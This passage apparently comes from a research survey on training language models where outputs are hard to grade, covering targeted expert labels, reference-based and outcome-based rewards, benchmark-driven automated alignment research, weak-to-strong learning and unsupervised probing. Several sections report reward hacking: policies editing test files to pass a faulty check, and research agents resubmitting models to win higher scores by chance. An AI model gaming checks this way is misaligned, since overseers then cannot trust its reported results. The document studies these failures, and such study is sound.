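Suppose three networks all give the first response in one pair a 50% chance of winning, but give the first response in another pair 10%, 50% and 90%. The predictions average 50% for both pairs. All three networks predict a close call on the first pair, so an expert's judgment of it would improve them little. Their predictions for the second pair differ widely, which shows *epistemic uncertainty*, the kind that comes from having too little training data. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that a standard reward model does not capture this uncertainty because it gives only a single score.

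In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The networks varied least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most on "positive" and "Neutral." The first two answers mean the same thing, so asking an expert to choose between them would waste the expert's time.

### Savings from targeted labels

The largest saving with labels from people comes from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*. They looked for comparisons that a language model had probably labelled wrongly:

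1. GPT-4o picks the better response in every pair.
2. A reward model learns from GPT-4o's choices.
3. The program ranks the pairs by the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o picked, minus its score for the other response. A low or negative difference suggests a wrong label, because it conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data.
4. The program reverses the labels at the very bottom of the ranking without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above those.
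5. The reward model trains again on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the GPT-4o labels that look most reliable. The process then returns to step 3.

The researchers used two existing datasets of human preferences, one about helpful and harmless replies and one about summaries, and revealed human labels only for the comparisons their method selected. On the replies, with 6% of the data labelled by people, the reward model agreed with human choices 89.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. On the summaries, using human labels for 7% of the data raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. But 6% of 100,000 comparisons is still 6,000 labels, which is a lot to ask of a specialist.

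On the replies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred policies trained on the resulting labels to the starting model 58.1% of the time. It preferred policies trained with the same number of human labels on random pairs 52.5% of the time, and those trained with human labels on every pair 55.7% of the time.

The improvement did not come from selection alone, however. When the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful GPT-4o labels, five rounds of targeted labelling raised agreement on the replies only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The random comparison also seems to have lacked both steps, which may be why it did worse.

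In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) asked for a label only when the policy was unsure which of two responses was better. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more probable training has made it. If the two scores differed by at least 1.5, they used the policy's prediction as the label. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means the policy was at least 82% sure which response would win. The other labels came from an existing dataset of 62,000 comparisons, which they describe as human preferences.

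| Training | Labels used | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on every pair | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped partway | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Selection, ignoring confident pairs | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |
| Selection, with the policy labelling confident pairs | 32,000 | 59.01 |

The full method used about half the labels and scored slightly higher. But selection that ignored the confident pairs did no better than ordinary DPO stopped partway, so the gain seems to come from the policy's own labels. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 3.6 points, while the average of the other five scores fell slightly. None of the six benchmarks measures how well the policy's outputs match the preferences it was trained on.

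Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving, measured with a simulated rater, comes partly from constant updating. They also ran a version that updated just as often but picked two of the 16 responses at random to ask about, and they attribute a large gain to constant updating and another to selection. Their ensemble learned from thousands of choices, but after only a few hundred, its members might differ mainly because of their random starting weights.

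### When random selection did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested selection on four models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The labels came from reward models and from models in the GPT-5 family, so this was also a simulation. The selection rule picked the prompts where the policy was least certain what to write, then the response pairs whose scores differed most. It brought no consistent gain over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The extra time would matter less if an expert needed 10 minutes to read each output.

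The authors suggest that the current policy's own outputs are already varied and relevant, so a random sample of them is nearly as useful for training as a chosen one. Their rule is also quite different from the others, because it selects pairs on which the policy is confident, and Ji and colleagues skip those pairs. The result is therefore weak evidence against choosing uncertain pairs, or against using an ensemble.

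Selection did help in one case, when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness. Some runs on random pairs collapsed, and the model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge. With selection, the average loss was at most 0.4 points.

Ye and Benton tested selection methods in a setting closer to that of a developer with few labels, although their expert was also a model. They picked examples for the judge's prompt from a pool of about 100 outputs. Max-variance and max-disagreement selection gave no higher advantage correlation than random choice, either on the original policy's outputs or on the policy's outputs after training.

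A grading prompt can hold only 5 to 10 full critiques, which limits how much any rule for choosing outputs can help. The prompts also varied by chance, and two prompts written from the same outputs differed more than the averages for the different rules did. Suppose the correlations of such prompts have a standard deviation of 0.1. A comparison of ten prompts per rule would have a standard error of about 0.045, so it would probably miss an improvement of 0.05. The best of 20 prompts would be about 0.19 above average if the developer could measure them exactly. Writing more prompts from the same labels and keeping the best is therefore likely to help more than choosing the outputs carefully. Ye and Benton did not test selection for fine-tuning, where the judge learns from thousands of critiques and chance differences should matter less.

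A pair of outputs that the proxy can't rank confidently may also be hard for an expert to judge, and TASTE showed that labels on close calls are less reliable. Simulations can understate this problem with real experts. Using an ensemble to select pairs can avoid some of these close calls, but selecting the pairs with the smallest differences in score favors them.

### An agent that designs its own tests

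The rules so far pick from outputs that already exist. Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, let a language-model agent decide what to write as well as what to have graded. The work comes from Fulcrum, a company that studies AI agents. The agent has to discover what a hidden judge likes in a poem. It writes instructions for a poem-writing model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and chooses how many poems to submit. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6 with a secret rubric, scores each poem at a cost of one label. When the agent has finished, its best instructions produce poems on new topics for a final score *S*. To compare judges, the researchers rescale it:

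$$\hat{S}=\frac{S-S_{\text{blind}}}{S_{\text{rubric}}-S_{\text{blind}}}$$

Here *S*_blind is the average score for poems written with no guidance, and *S*_rubric is the average when the policy can see the rubric. This measure resembles PGR, but an agent could in principle score above 1.

Four models served as the agent, with five judges, three runs per judge and budgets of up to 10,000 labels. Average scores rose with the budget. Claude Fable 5 did best with small budgets but did not improve further with the largest one, where it scored about the same as Opus 4.6. One likely reason is that the agents tended to leave part of their budget unused.

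In one run with a budget of 1,000 labels, Fable 5 closed 91% of the gap on the hardest judge, whose rubric was modelled on Milton. Its first batch of poems averaged 3.3. It then tried broad styles, and free verse scored 3.0 while high Romantic verse scored 4.1. Next it looked for features that the best poems shared, added them to the instructions a few at a time, and ran counter-tests to check its conclusions. The final instructions scored 6.19 on new topics. The search used fewer than 500 labels, in 36 batches of 8 to 20 poems.

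In Ye and Benton's story setting, prompt optimization recovered none of the gap with a similar number of labels. But Ye and Benton measured the gap against a policy whose weights had changed, whereas Girit and colleagues measured it against a policy that could read the rubric, so the scales differ. The hidden rubrics also add up points for separate features and give partial credit, so discovering any one feature raises the score. A human reader's taste may not divide into separate features, and few experts would want to grade 36 small batches in a row.

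### Rare flaws and the average score

Targeted labels are most attractive when the developer is looking for something rare. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 stories, 50 of which (5%) contain a serious flaw, and the expert can read 50. A random 50 will include 2.5 flawed stories on average, with a 7% chance of including none. But suppose 20 of the flawed stories are among the 100 on which the judge's grades vary most. If the expert reads 50 of those 100 at random, she will find ten flawed stories on average.

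This selection method depends on the judge scoring flawed stories inconsistently. If the judge consistently gives them high scores, the 100 stories with the most variable scores might include only two flawed ones, and the expert would find one on average, fewer than with random selection. Training makes consistently overrated stories more common, so developers most need to catch these.

Targeting also distorts estimates of the policy's average quality if they are made from the targeted outputs. Suppose sound stories average 70 points, flawed ones average 30, and all 1,000 stories average 68. The 50 targeted stories include ten flawed ones and average 62. A developer who mistook 62 for the policy's average might stop a run that was going well. Prediction-powered inference would not remove the error, because it also assumes a random sample.

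She can get some of both benefits by drawing 25 stories at random from the 100 variable ones and 25 at random from the other 900. The variable stories make up 10% of the total, so their average gets a weight of 0.1, and the average of the others gets 0.9:

$$0.1\times 62+0.9\times 68.7\approx 68$$

The table assumes that the expert's scores for all the stories have a standard deviation of 15 points.

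| Stories the expert reads | Flaws found, on average | Estimated average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from all 1,000 | 2.5 | 68 | 2.1 |
| 50 from the 100 most variable | 10 | 62 | 2.8 |
| 25 from the 100 most variable and 25 from the rest, weighted | 5.8 | 68 | 2.6 |

The split sample finds more than twice as many flaws as the random one, but its estimate is somewhat less precise. That estimate is valid only because every story has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the expert reads only the 50 highest-ranked stories, the other 950 have no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct the average.

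## Rewards from reference texts, benchmarks and later outcomes

However carefully a developer chooses what the expert reads, each label covers only one output. Some other rewards can score any number of outputs without new labels. A developer can compare outputs with a good answer that an expert has already written, or with thousands of bug fixes that programmers have already made. Forecasts can be checked against what later happened, and a benchmark can measure the result that a piece of research is meant to achieve. However, these rewards cover only part of what an expert would judge.

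### Making an expert's answer more probable

Many datasets pair a question with an expert's answer. A program can't reliably tell whether a differently worded answer means the same thing, so developers often have a second model compare the two. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, do without the comparison. Their method, VeriFree, has three steps:

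1. The policy reads a question *x* and writes its reasoning *z*.
2. A program puts the expert's answer *y*\* where the policy's own answer would go.
3. The program calculates how probable the policy finds *y*\* after that reasoning. This probability is the reward.

$$R = \pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

Suppose the question is what researchers should add to a drug trial in which patients know whether they received the drug. The expert's answer is "a placebo". In one rollout, the reasoning is about patients' expectations, and the policy then gives "a placebo" a probability of 60%. In another, the reasoning is about the number of patients, and the probability is 10%. The rewards are 0.6 and 0.1, so the advantages are +0.25 and −0.25, and training makes the reasoning about expectations more likely.

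If only the expert's exact words count as correct, this reward equals the average of a verifiable one. A policy that sampled an answer would earn 1 with probability π(*y*\*|*x*, *z*) and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is that probability. Calculating the average directly removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

Training also makes the expert's answer more probable, in proportion to the reward. Some earlier methods raised its probability equally, whatever the reasoning before it. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the answer is 6 apples but the policy's reasoning leads to 7. Equal weighting would still teach the policy to write "6" after that reasoning.

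They trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many fields. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with subjects from law to physics, their method raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a separate model that checked the answers. The two methods did equally well with the smallest model.

The reward measures only whether the reasoning leads to the expert's conclusion, so an unsound argument that reaches that conclusion gets the same reward as a sound one.

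### When many answers are good

Suppose that after a third rollout in the drug example, the policy gives "a dummy pill" a probability of 85% and "a placebo" a probability of 5%. The rollout's reward is 0.05, the lowest of the three, even though "a dummy pill" is also correct. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens, which limits how much the wording can vary. When they added equivalent answers to a set of mathematics problems, results improved only slightly.

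On a fuzzy task, good answers differ in substance as well as wording. If an expert's reference plan proposes a survey, an equally good plan for a field trial would not make the reference text more probable, and a careless survey plan might earn a higher reward. Training would then push the policy toward the choice that one expert happened to make.

Three papers propose partial remedies. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) rewards the policy's answer according to how probable the expert's answer is after it, so "a dummy pill" could get some credit for being close to "a placebo". *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has the policy write several answers and counts how many are on a list of valid ones, but no such list could be complete for a task like writing short stories. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) argues that rubrics drawn from one reference have the same weakness,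 and proposes counting errors instead. This works when it is easier to describe what makes an output bad than what makes it good.

The probability of a long answer is also too small to work well as a reward. If the policy gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability of 80%, the whole answer has a probability of less than 1 in 10⁴⁸. Better reasoning might raise each token's probability to 81%, but the reward would still be practically zero. Using the logarithm of the answer's probability avoids this, since it rises from about −111.6 to −105.4. *RLPR* (2025) instead averages the probabilities of the individual tokens.

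*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. On long answers, including mathematical proofs, models rewarded with plain probability learned almost nothing about the reference texts. Log-probability only matched ordinary next-token training on the references, and the models nearly stopped reasoning. On proofs, Llama's average reasoning length fell from 474 tokens to 9. Forcing the models to keep reasoning at length made the results worse.

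Reinforcement learning therefore did not improve on simple imitation in these experiments. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention an earlier project that did beat imitation on long answers, after training for about ten times as long. The experiments measured only how well the models predicted the reference text, so they don't show whether the proofs were good.

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, had more success with fiction. Their policy reads a summary of a novel so far, notes on its characters and a short synopsis of the next chapter, then writes a detailed plan for that chapter. A frozen copy of the original model uses the plan to write the chapter. The reward depends on how much the plan helps this copy predict the chapter that the author really wrote:

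$$I = \left(1-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x,a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}\right)\times 100$$

Here *x* is the information about the story, *a* the plan and *y* the real chapter. PPL is *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts each token on average. If the plan lowers perplexity from 12.0 to 11.7, the improvement *I* is 2.5%. An improvement of 2% or more gets the full reward of 1, and smaller ones get 0.9, 0.5 or 0. Before training, the plans made prediction slightly worse on average.

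Gurung and Lapata trained a policy on 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books. The reward does not measure quality, but human readers who compared pairs of chapters preferred those written from the trained policy's plans on almost every measure, most clearly in science fiction and fantasy.

The synopsis probably helps a good deal. It comes from a summary of the real chapter, so it fixes the main events and rules out most of the other good chapters the author could have written. The reward measures how well the plan fills in those events the way the published author did. It doesn't measure the choice of events or give credit for a chapter better than the original.

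### Matching human demonstrations

A large collection of human work can also show what people's outputs have in common, without treating any one of them as the right answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine such a collection with a verifiable reward. They train a second model, called a *discriminator*, to tell human outputs from the policy's. The policy's reward is

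$$R = c(x,y)\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

where *c* is 1 if the output passes its check and 0 if it fails, and *D* is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the output. The function φ selects what the discriminator sees, such as the finished code without the reasoning. A bug fix that passes its tests and has a 60% chance of being human earns 0.6. A complete rewrite that also passes but looks human with a probability of only 5% earns 0.05, and a fix that fails earns nothing.

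The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, which discourages the policy from overusing any one feature. Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone but 50% of the policy's do. If the discriminator trained on equal numbers of stories from each source and could use only tone to tell them apart, its best estimate of the probability that an ominous story is human would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. For other stories, it would be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. Ominous stories would therefore earn a lower reward until the policy wrote them as often as people do, at which point both estimates would be 50%.

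Damani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- **Fixing bugs.** With 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone. The policy made small edits like a human programmer's, whereas training on the tests alone taught it to rewrite whole programs.
- **Writing stories.** No program can check a story, so a judge model decided whether the policy's story was better than a human one. The demonstrations were 25,000 popular stories from Reddit. A stronger judge preferred the policy's stories to human ones 22% of the time after training, up from 2%.
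- **Solving arithmetic puzzles with a faulty check.** The policy could pass by editing the test file. With demonstrations, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the policy cheated about 1% of the time.

Training on the story judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the stories were ominous and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

KL penalties did not prevent cheating in the puzzle experiment. The researchers tried imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the policy cheated more than 96% of the time with no penalty and with each of two penalty strengths. Editing a test changes few tokens, so a policy can cheat while its KL divergence from the original stays low. The discriminator evaluates the whole submission, and it soon learned that edited tests usually came from the policy, even though 10% of the demonstrations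 also involved cheating.

When the discriminator was given complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and training became unstable. It worked better with summaries of plot, style and tone, but then it couldn't reward anything the summaries left out, such as the quality of individual sentences.

The discriminator's score measures how typical an output is of human work. Outputs better than human work earn no extra reward, and an excellent story unlike any in the collection would score poorly, so the check has to measure quality. When Damani and colleagues trained on the discriminator alone, the policy learned to make small edits but didn't get better at fixing bugs. For stories, the check was a judge model, which has the weaknesses of any other proxy.

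The method also needs many demonstrations. Programmers and Reddit users had already written tens of thousands of them, but few narrow research fields have that many good plans on record. Damani and colleagues leave the problem of training with few demonstrations to future work.

### Learning from what happened later

Grading a forecast requires no expert once the outcome is known. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this principle in *Future-as-Label* to turn old news into training data. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that generates such data.

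For each example, they fixed a date and wrote a yes-or-no question about what would happen after it. The policy, Qwen3-32B, saw only news published by that date and had to state a probability *p*. A separate model with access to later news decided what had happened, without seeing the forecasts. With *y* equal to 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, the reward is

$$R = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

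Suppose the policy makes four forecasts of 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%, and the event occurs. The rewards are −0.11, −0.36, −0.69 and −1.61, with an average of −0.69. The advantages are about +0.59, +0.33, 0 and −0.92, so training mainly discourages the forecast of 20%.

A policy also maximizes this reward on average by reporting its uncertainty honestly. If events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, a policy that predicts 70% gets an average reward of −0.61, while one that predicts 90% gets −0.76 because it receives a large penalty whenever the event doesn't happen.

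Turtel and colleagues trained on 5,120 questions with forecast dates up to January 2025. They tested the trained model on 500 later questions made in the same way and 293 that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting website. The *Brier score* in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. *Calibration error* is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower values are better for both.

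| Model | Brier score, generated questions | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.243 | 0.247 | 0.22 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.248 | 0.239 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.10 |

The trained model beat one seven times its size. However, answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the untrained model had learned almost nothing useful about forecasting. Part of the gain probably came from making its forecasts less extreme. The comparison includes no human forecasters, so we can't tell how close the trained model came to expert performance.

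The reward measures whether a probability was accurate, but not the quality of the explanation or the choice of question. Deciding what is worth forecasting is often the harder part of an analyst's job.

Extending the method to research plans is difficult because a plan changes what happens. An election has the same result whatever the policy predicts, so the result of one old election can be used to grade any number of new forecasts. But if the policy proposes an experiment that nobody has run, someone has to run it to get a result, and a group of 16 plans could require 16 experiments. Past experiments could still be used to train a policy to predict results, which might help it choose between plans.

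### Outcomes that are unsafe to observe

For some tasks, outcome feedback is dangerous to collect rather than slow. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between getting direct feedback and collecting it safely. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

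For many fuzzy tasks, developers can wait and observe the outcome, because a failed attempt does limited harm. It is hard to judge whether a document about company culture is good, but a company could in principle measure its effect on profit. Developers can likewise see whether an idea for making AI systems more capable eventually raises benchmark scores. Such feedback may be slow and expensive.

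Research on preventing catastrophic behaviour in a very capable AI system may have no comparable source of reward. The direct test would be to deploy the system and see whether it causes a catastrophe, but if it did, developers could not learn from the mistake and try again. Rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators is safer, but a policy could exploit that reward like any other proxy. Turtel and colleagues' forecasting method doesn't solve the problem either, because it needs thousands of events with known outcomes.

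Griffin concludes that alignment research could fall behind capabilities research even if the problems in alignment are solvable. The argument depends on how much researchers can learn from harmless failures in weaker systems. If those failures resemble the dangerous ones closely enough, feedback from them may be sufficient. Griffin treats this as an open question and says his note mostly restates existing ideas.

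### Benchmarks as targets for automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published in August 2026 through the Anthropic Fellows Program, shows how much safe, indirect feedback can achieve. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find ways to train small open models to behave better on ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattering the user's opinions, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

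Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. Their own weights never changed, so they used the benchmark score to guide a search, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

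For each of three to five benchmarks, the program calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean:

$$S=\left(\prod_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}\right)^{1/B}$$

A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.4, but one that closes 90%, 30% and 0% scores 0, although its ordinary average is also 40%. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. This mattered because methods the agents had tuned on a single benchmark did not generalize.

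The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten failures. The best method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents tried to cheat in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven.

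The researchers don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not see their scores and revise their ideas. They also point out that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upward, while humans supplied only about four ideas per failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities, so the human results there were weak.

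Another experiment gives better evidence of what people added. Thirty fresh runs started from a human idea and thirty started without one, and the two groups did about equally well. Experts may no longer be needed to choose the method for problems with good benchmarks.

The benchmark score captures whether a method reduces the measured failure. Several judgements remain with people:

- **Which failures matter.** The agents had nothing to work on without a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may not have one.
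- **Whether a benchmark measures the failure.** The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark.
- **How much harm to other abilities is acceptable.** Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed because the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.
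- **Whether the improvement will last in use.** The study did not test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. They caution that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

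They also tried a case closer to the one that worries Griffin, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Simulated conversations that probe for bad behaviour replaced the benchmarks. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on these tests, against 72% for the released model. But the same kind of test both guided the search and measured the result, and people would still have to judge whether a model that behaves well in simulated conversations will do so when the stakes are real.

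## Transfer from easier tasks and training without labels

When a task has no benchmark, later outcome or reference text to learn from, a developer can train the policy with other supervision and hope that the ability carries over. This supervision can come from easier tasks that someone can check, from a weaker model that does the task badly, or from consistency among the policy's own answers. These methods need few or no expert labels on the task itself, but without such labels it is hard to tell whether they have worked.

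### Training on easier questions

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained open models of up to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and general-knowledge trivia. The models often did fairly well on the hard questions, and sometimes as well as models trained on hard questions. Hard questions also cost more to label and their labels contained more errors, so buying labels for easy questions could be the better choice even if only hard questions matter.

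Suppose an expert can judge a one-paragraph plan in 2 minutes and a full plan in 20. In ten hours, she can judge 300 one-paragraph plans or 30 full ones. Judging the short plans is the better use of her time if the same faults spoil both kinds. A missing control group would show up in a paragraph, but an impossible schedule might appear only in the full plan. Hase and colleagues' easy and hard questions all had short, known answers, so their results don't show how well training on short plans would transfer to full ones.

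### Does training on checkable tasks improve fuzzy ones?

A bolder idea is to train on every task a program can check and rely on the skills transferring to the rest. Bowkis and colleagues trace this idea to a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He suggested that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of tasks, most of them verifiable, would carry over to other kinds of work. Models already write well even though no program can check writing, which seems to support his view.

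Bowkis and colleagues think writing is a misleading example of transfer. People can judge writing reliably, so developers can train models on human feedback or on a model's criticism of its own drafts. They think this training explains the improvement in models' writing better than transfer does. If they are right, progress in writing is little evidence about progress on tasks that people judge badly.

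Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer in both directions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts in each run, changing only the source of the prompts and the reward. The reward came either from a verifier that had the known answers or from a reward model that never saw them. They measured conversational ability by win rates, decided by a judge model, on two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

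| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many fields | Verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

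In these results, training on mathematics improved chat performance, but less than chat training did. Training on mathematics with a verifier gave 71% of the Arena-Hard improvement from chat training and 45% of the AlpacaEval improvement, without any feedback on conversation. Widening the checked questions from mathematics to many fields added only 1.7 points on Arena-Hard and 5.2 on AlpacaEval. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many fields, scored 65.0% on Arena-Hard and 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Using a reward model and open-ended prompts closed the gap with chat training, but adding more checkable questions of this kind did not.

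The transfer from mathematics may also be less impressive than it looks, because the starting model had only learned to predict text, and almost any reinforcement learning might teach such a model to give complete, orderly answers. Chat training raised the mathematics score nearly as much as mathematics training did, which suggests that both drew out abilities the model already had.

The experiment can't settle the dispute, because Amodei's suggestion concerns much larger models and a much wider range of tasks. People also judge conversation well, so the experiment does not test the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. No person rated the responses. A second judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower win rates but ranked the three policies it compared similarly.

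Bowkis and colleagues also consider a narrower form of transfer, in which developers train a model on a checkable task closely related to the one they want done. For example, a model could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model learns to predict the wrong thing. Developers also can't measure the transfer directly, because they would have to grade the new tests, which the method was meant to avoid.

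### Learning from a weaker model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can learn a task from a supervisor that does it worse. In their experiments at OpenAI, a small model took the place of the human supervisor:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
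3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to show what it could do with perfect supervision.

They measured the result by PGR, with the supervisor's accuracy as the starting point instead of the untrained model's.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A reward for confidence raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest difference in size |
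| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs closer in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT responses | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on text without labels |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned about the task from ordinary text, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. The reward for confidence builds on this idea by encouraging the student to commit to its own prediction even when it differs from the label, so the student copies fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The results were worst for predicting preferences, the task most like building a proxy reward.

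When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, longer training made the student imitate its errors, sometimes during the first pass through the data. Using correct labels to find the best stopping point increased the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language questions and 5 on preferences. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because the method is supposed to work without correct labels. A developer who has a few hundred expert labels could use them this way.

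A large model may have more difficulty outperforming its supervisors when they are humans instead of small models, because it was trained on a great deal of human writing and could imitate human errors more easily. Its training text also contained people's answers to questions like those in the experiment, which may have made good performance unusually easy to elicit.

Later theory supports the warning about overfitting. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the main limits are the quality of the weak model and too much training on its labels. Bowkis and colleagues report that by 2026 AI agents were searching for methods that score well on metrics such as PGR. Chen and colleagues tested a version of the idea with two current models, Claude Sonnet 5 and an early Claude Opus 4.8.

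### Looking for consistent answers inside a model

The third approach uses no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. CCS works on a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

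1. A program writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. The model reads both versions, and the program records its activations.
3. The program subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", so that the word itself no longer separates the two groups.
4. A *probe*, a simple formula with adjustable weights, turns the activations for each version into a probability that it is true.

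If these probabilities are *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", training adjusts the probe to reduce the average over all questions of

$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
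| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could minimize the loss by answering 0.5 to everything if the confidence term were removed, or by calling every version false if the consistency term were removed.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any lean toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

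The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups is true, so Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever assignment scored higher. In practice, a few labels would be enough to choose between them. If the probe is right 71% of the time, choosing the assignment that agrees with most of 15 correctly labeled examples would identify the true group about 95% of the time.

A more serious problem is that many features besides truth have opposite values in the two versions of a question, such as whether the answer agrees with someone's stated opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No". The next most prominent difference may not reflect the model's knowledge.

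### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement, that each label should be easy to predict from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels *D* with the highest score

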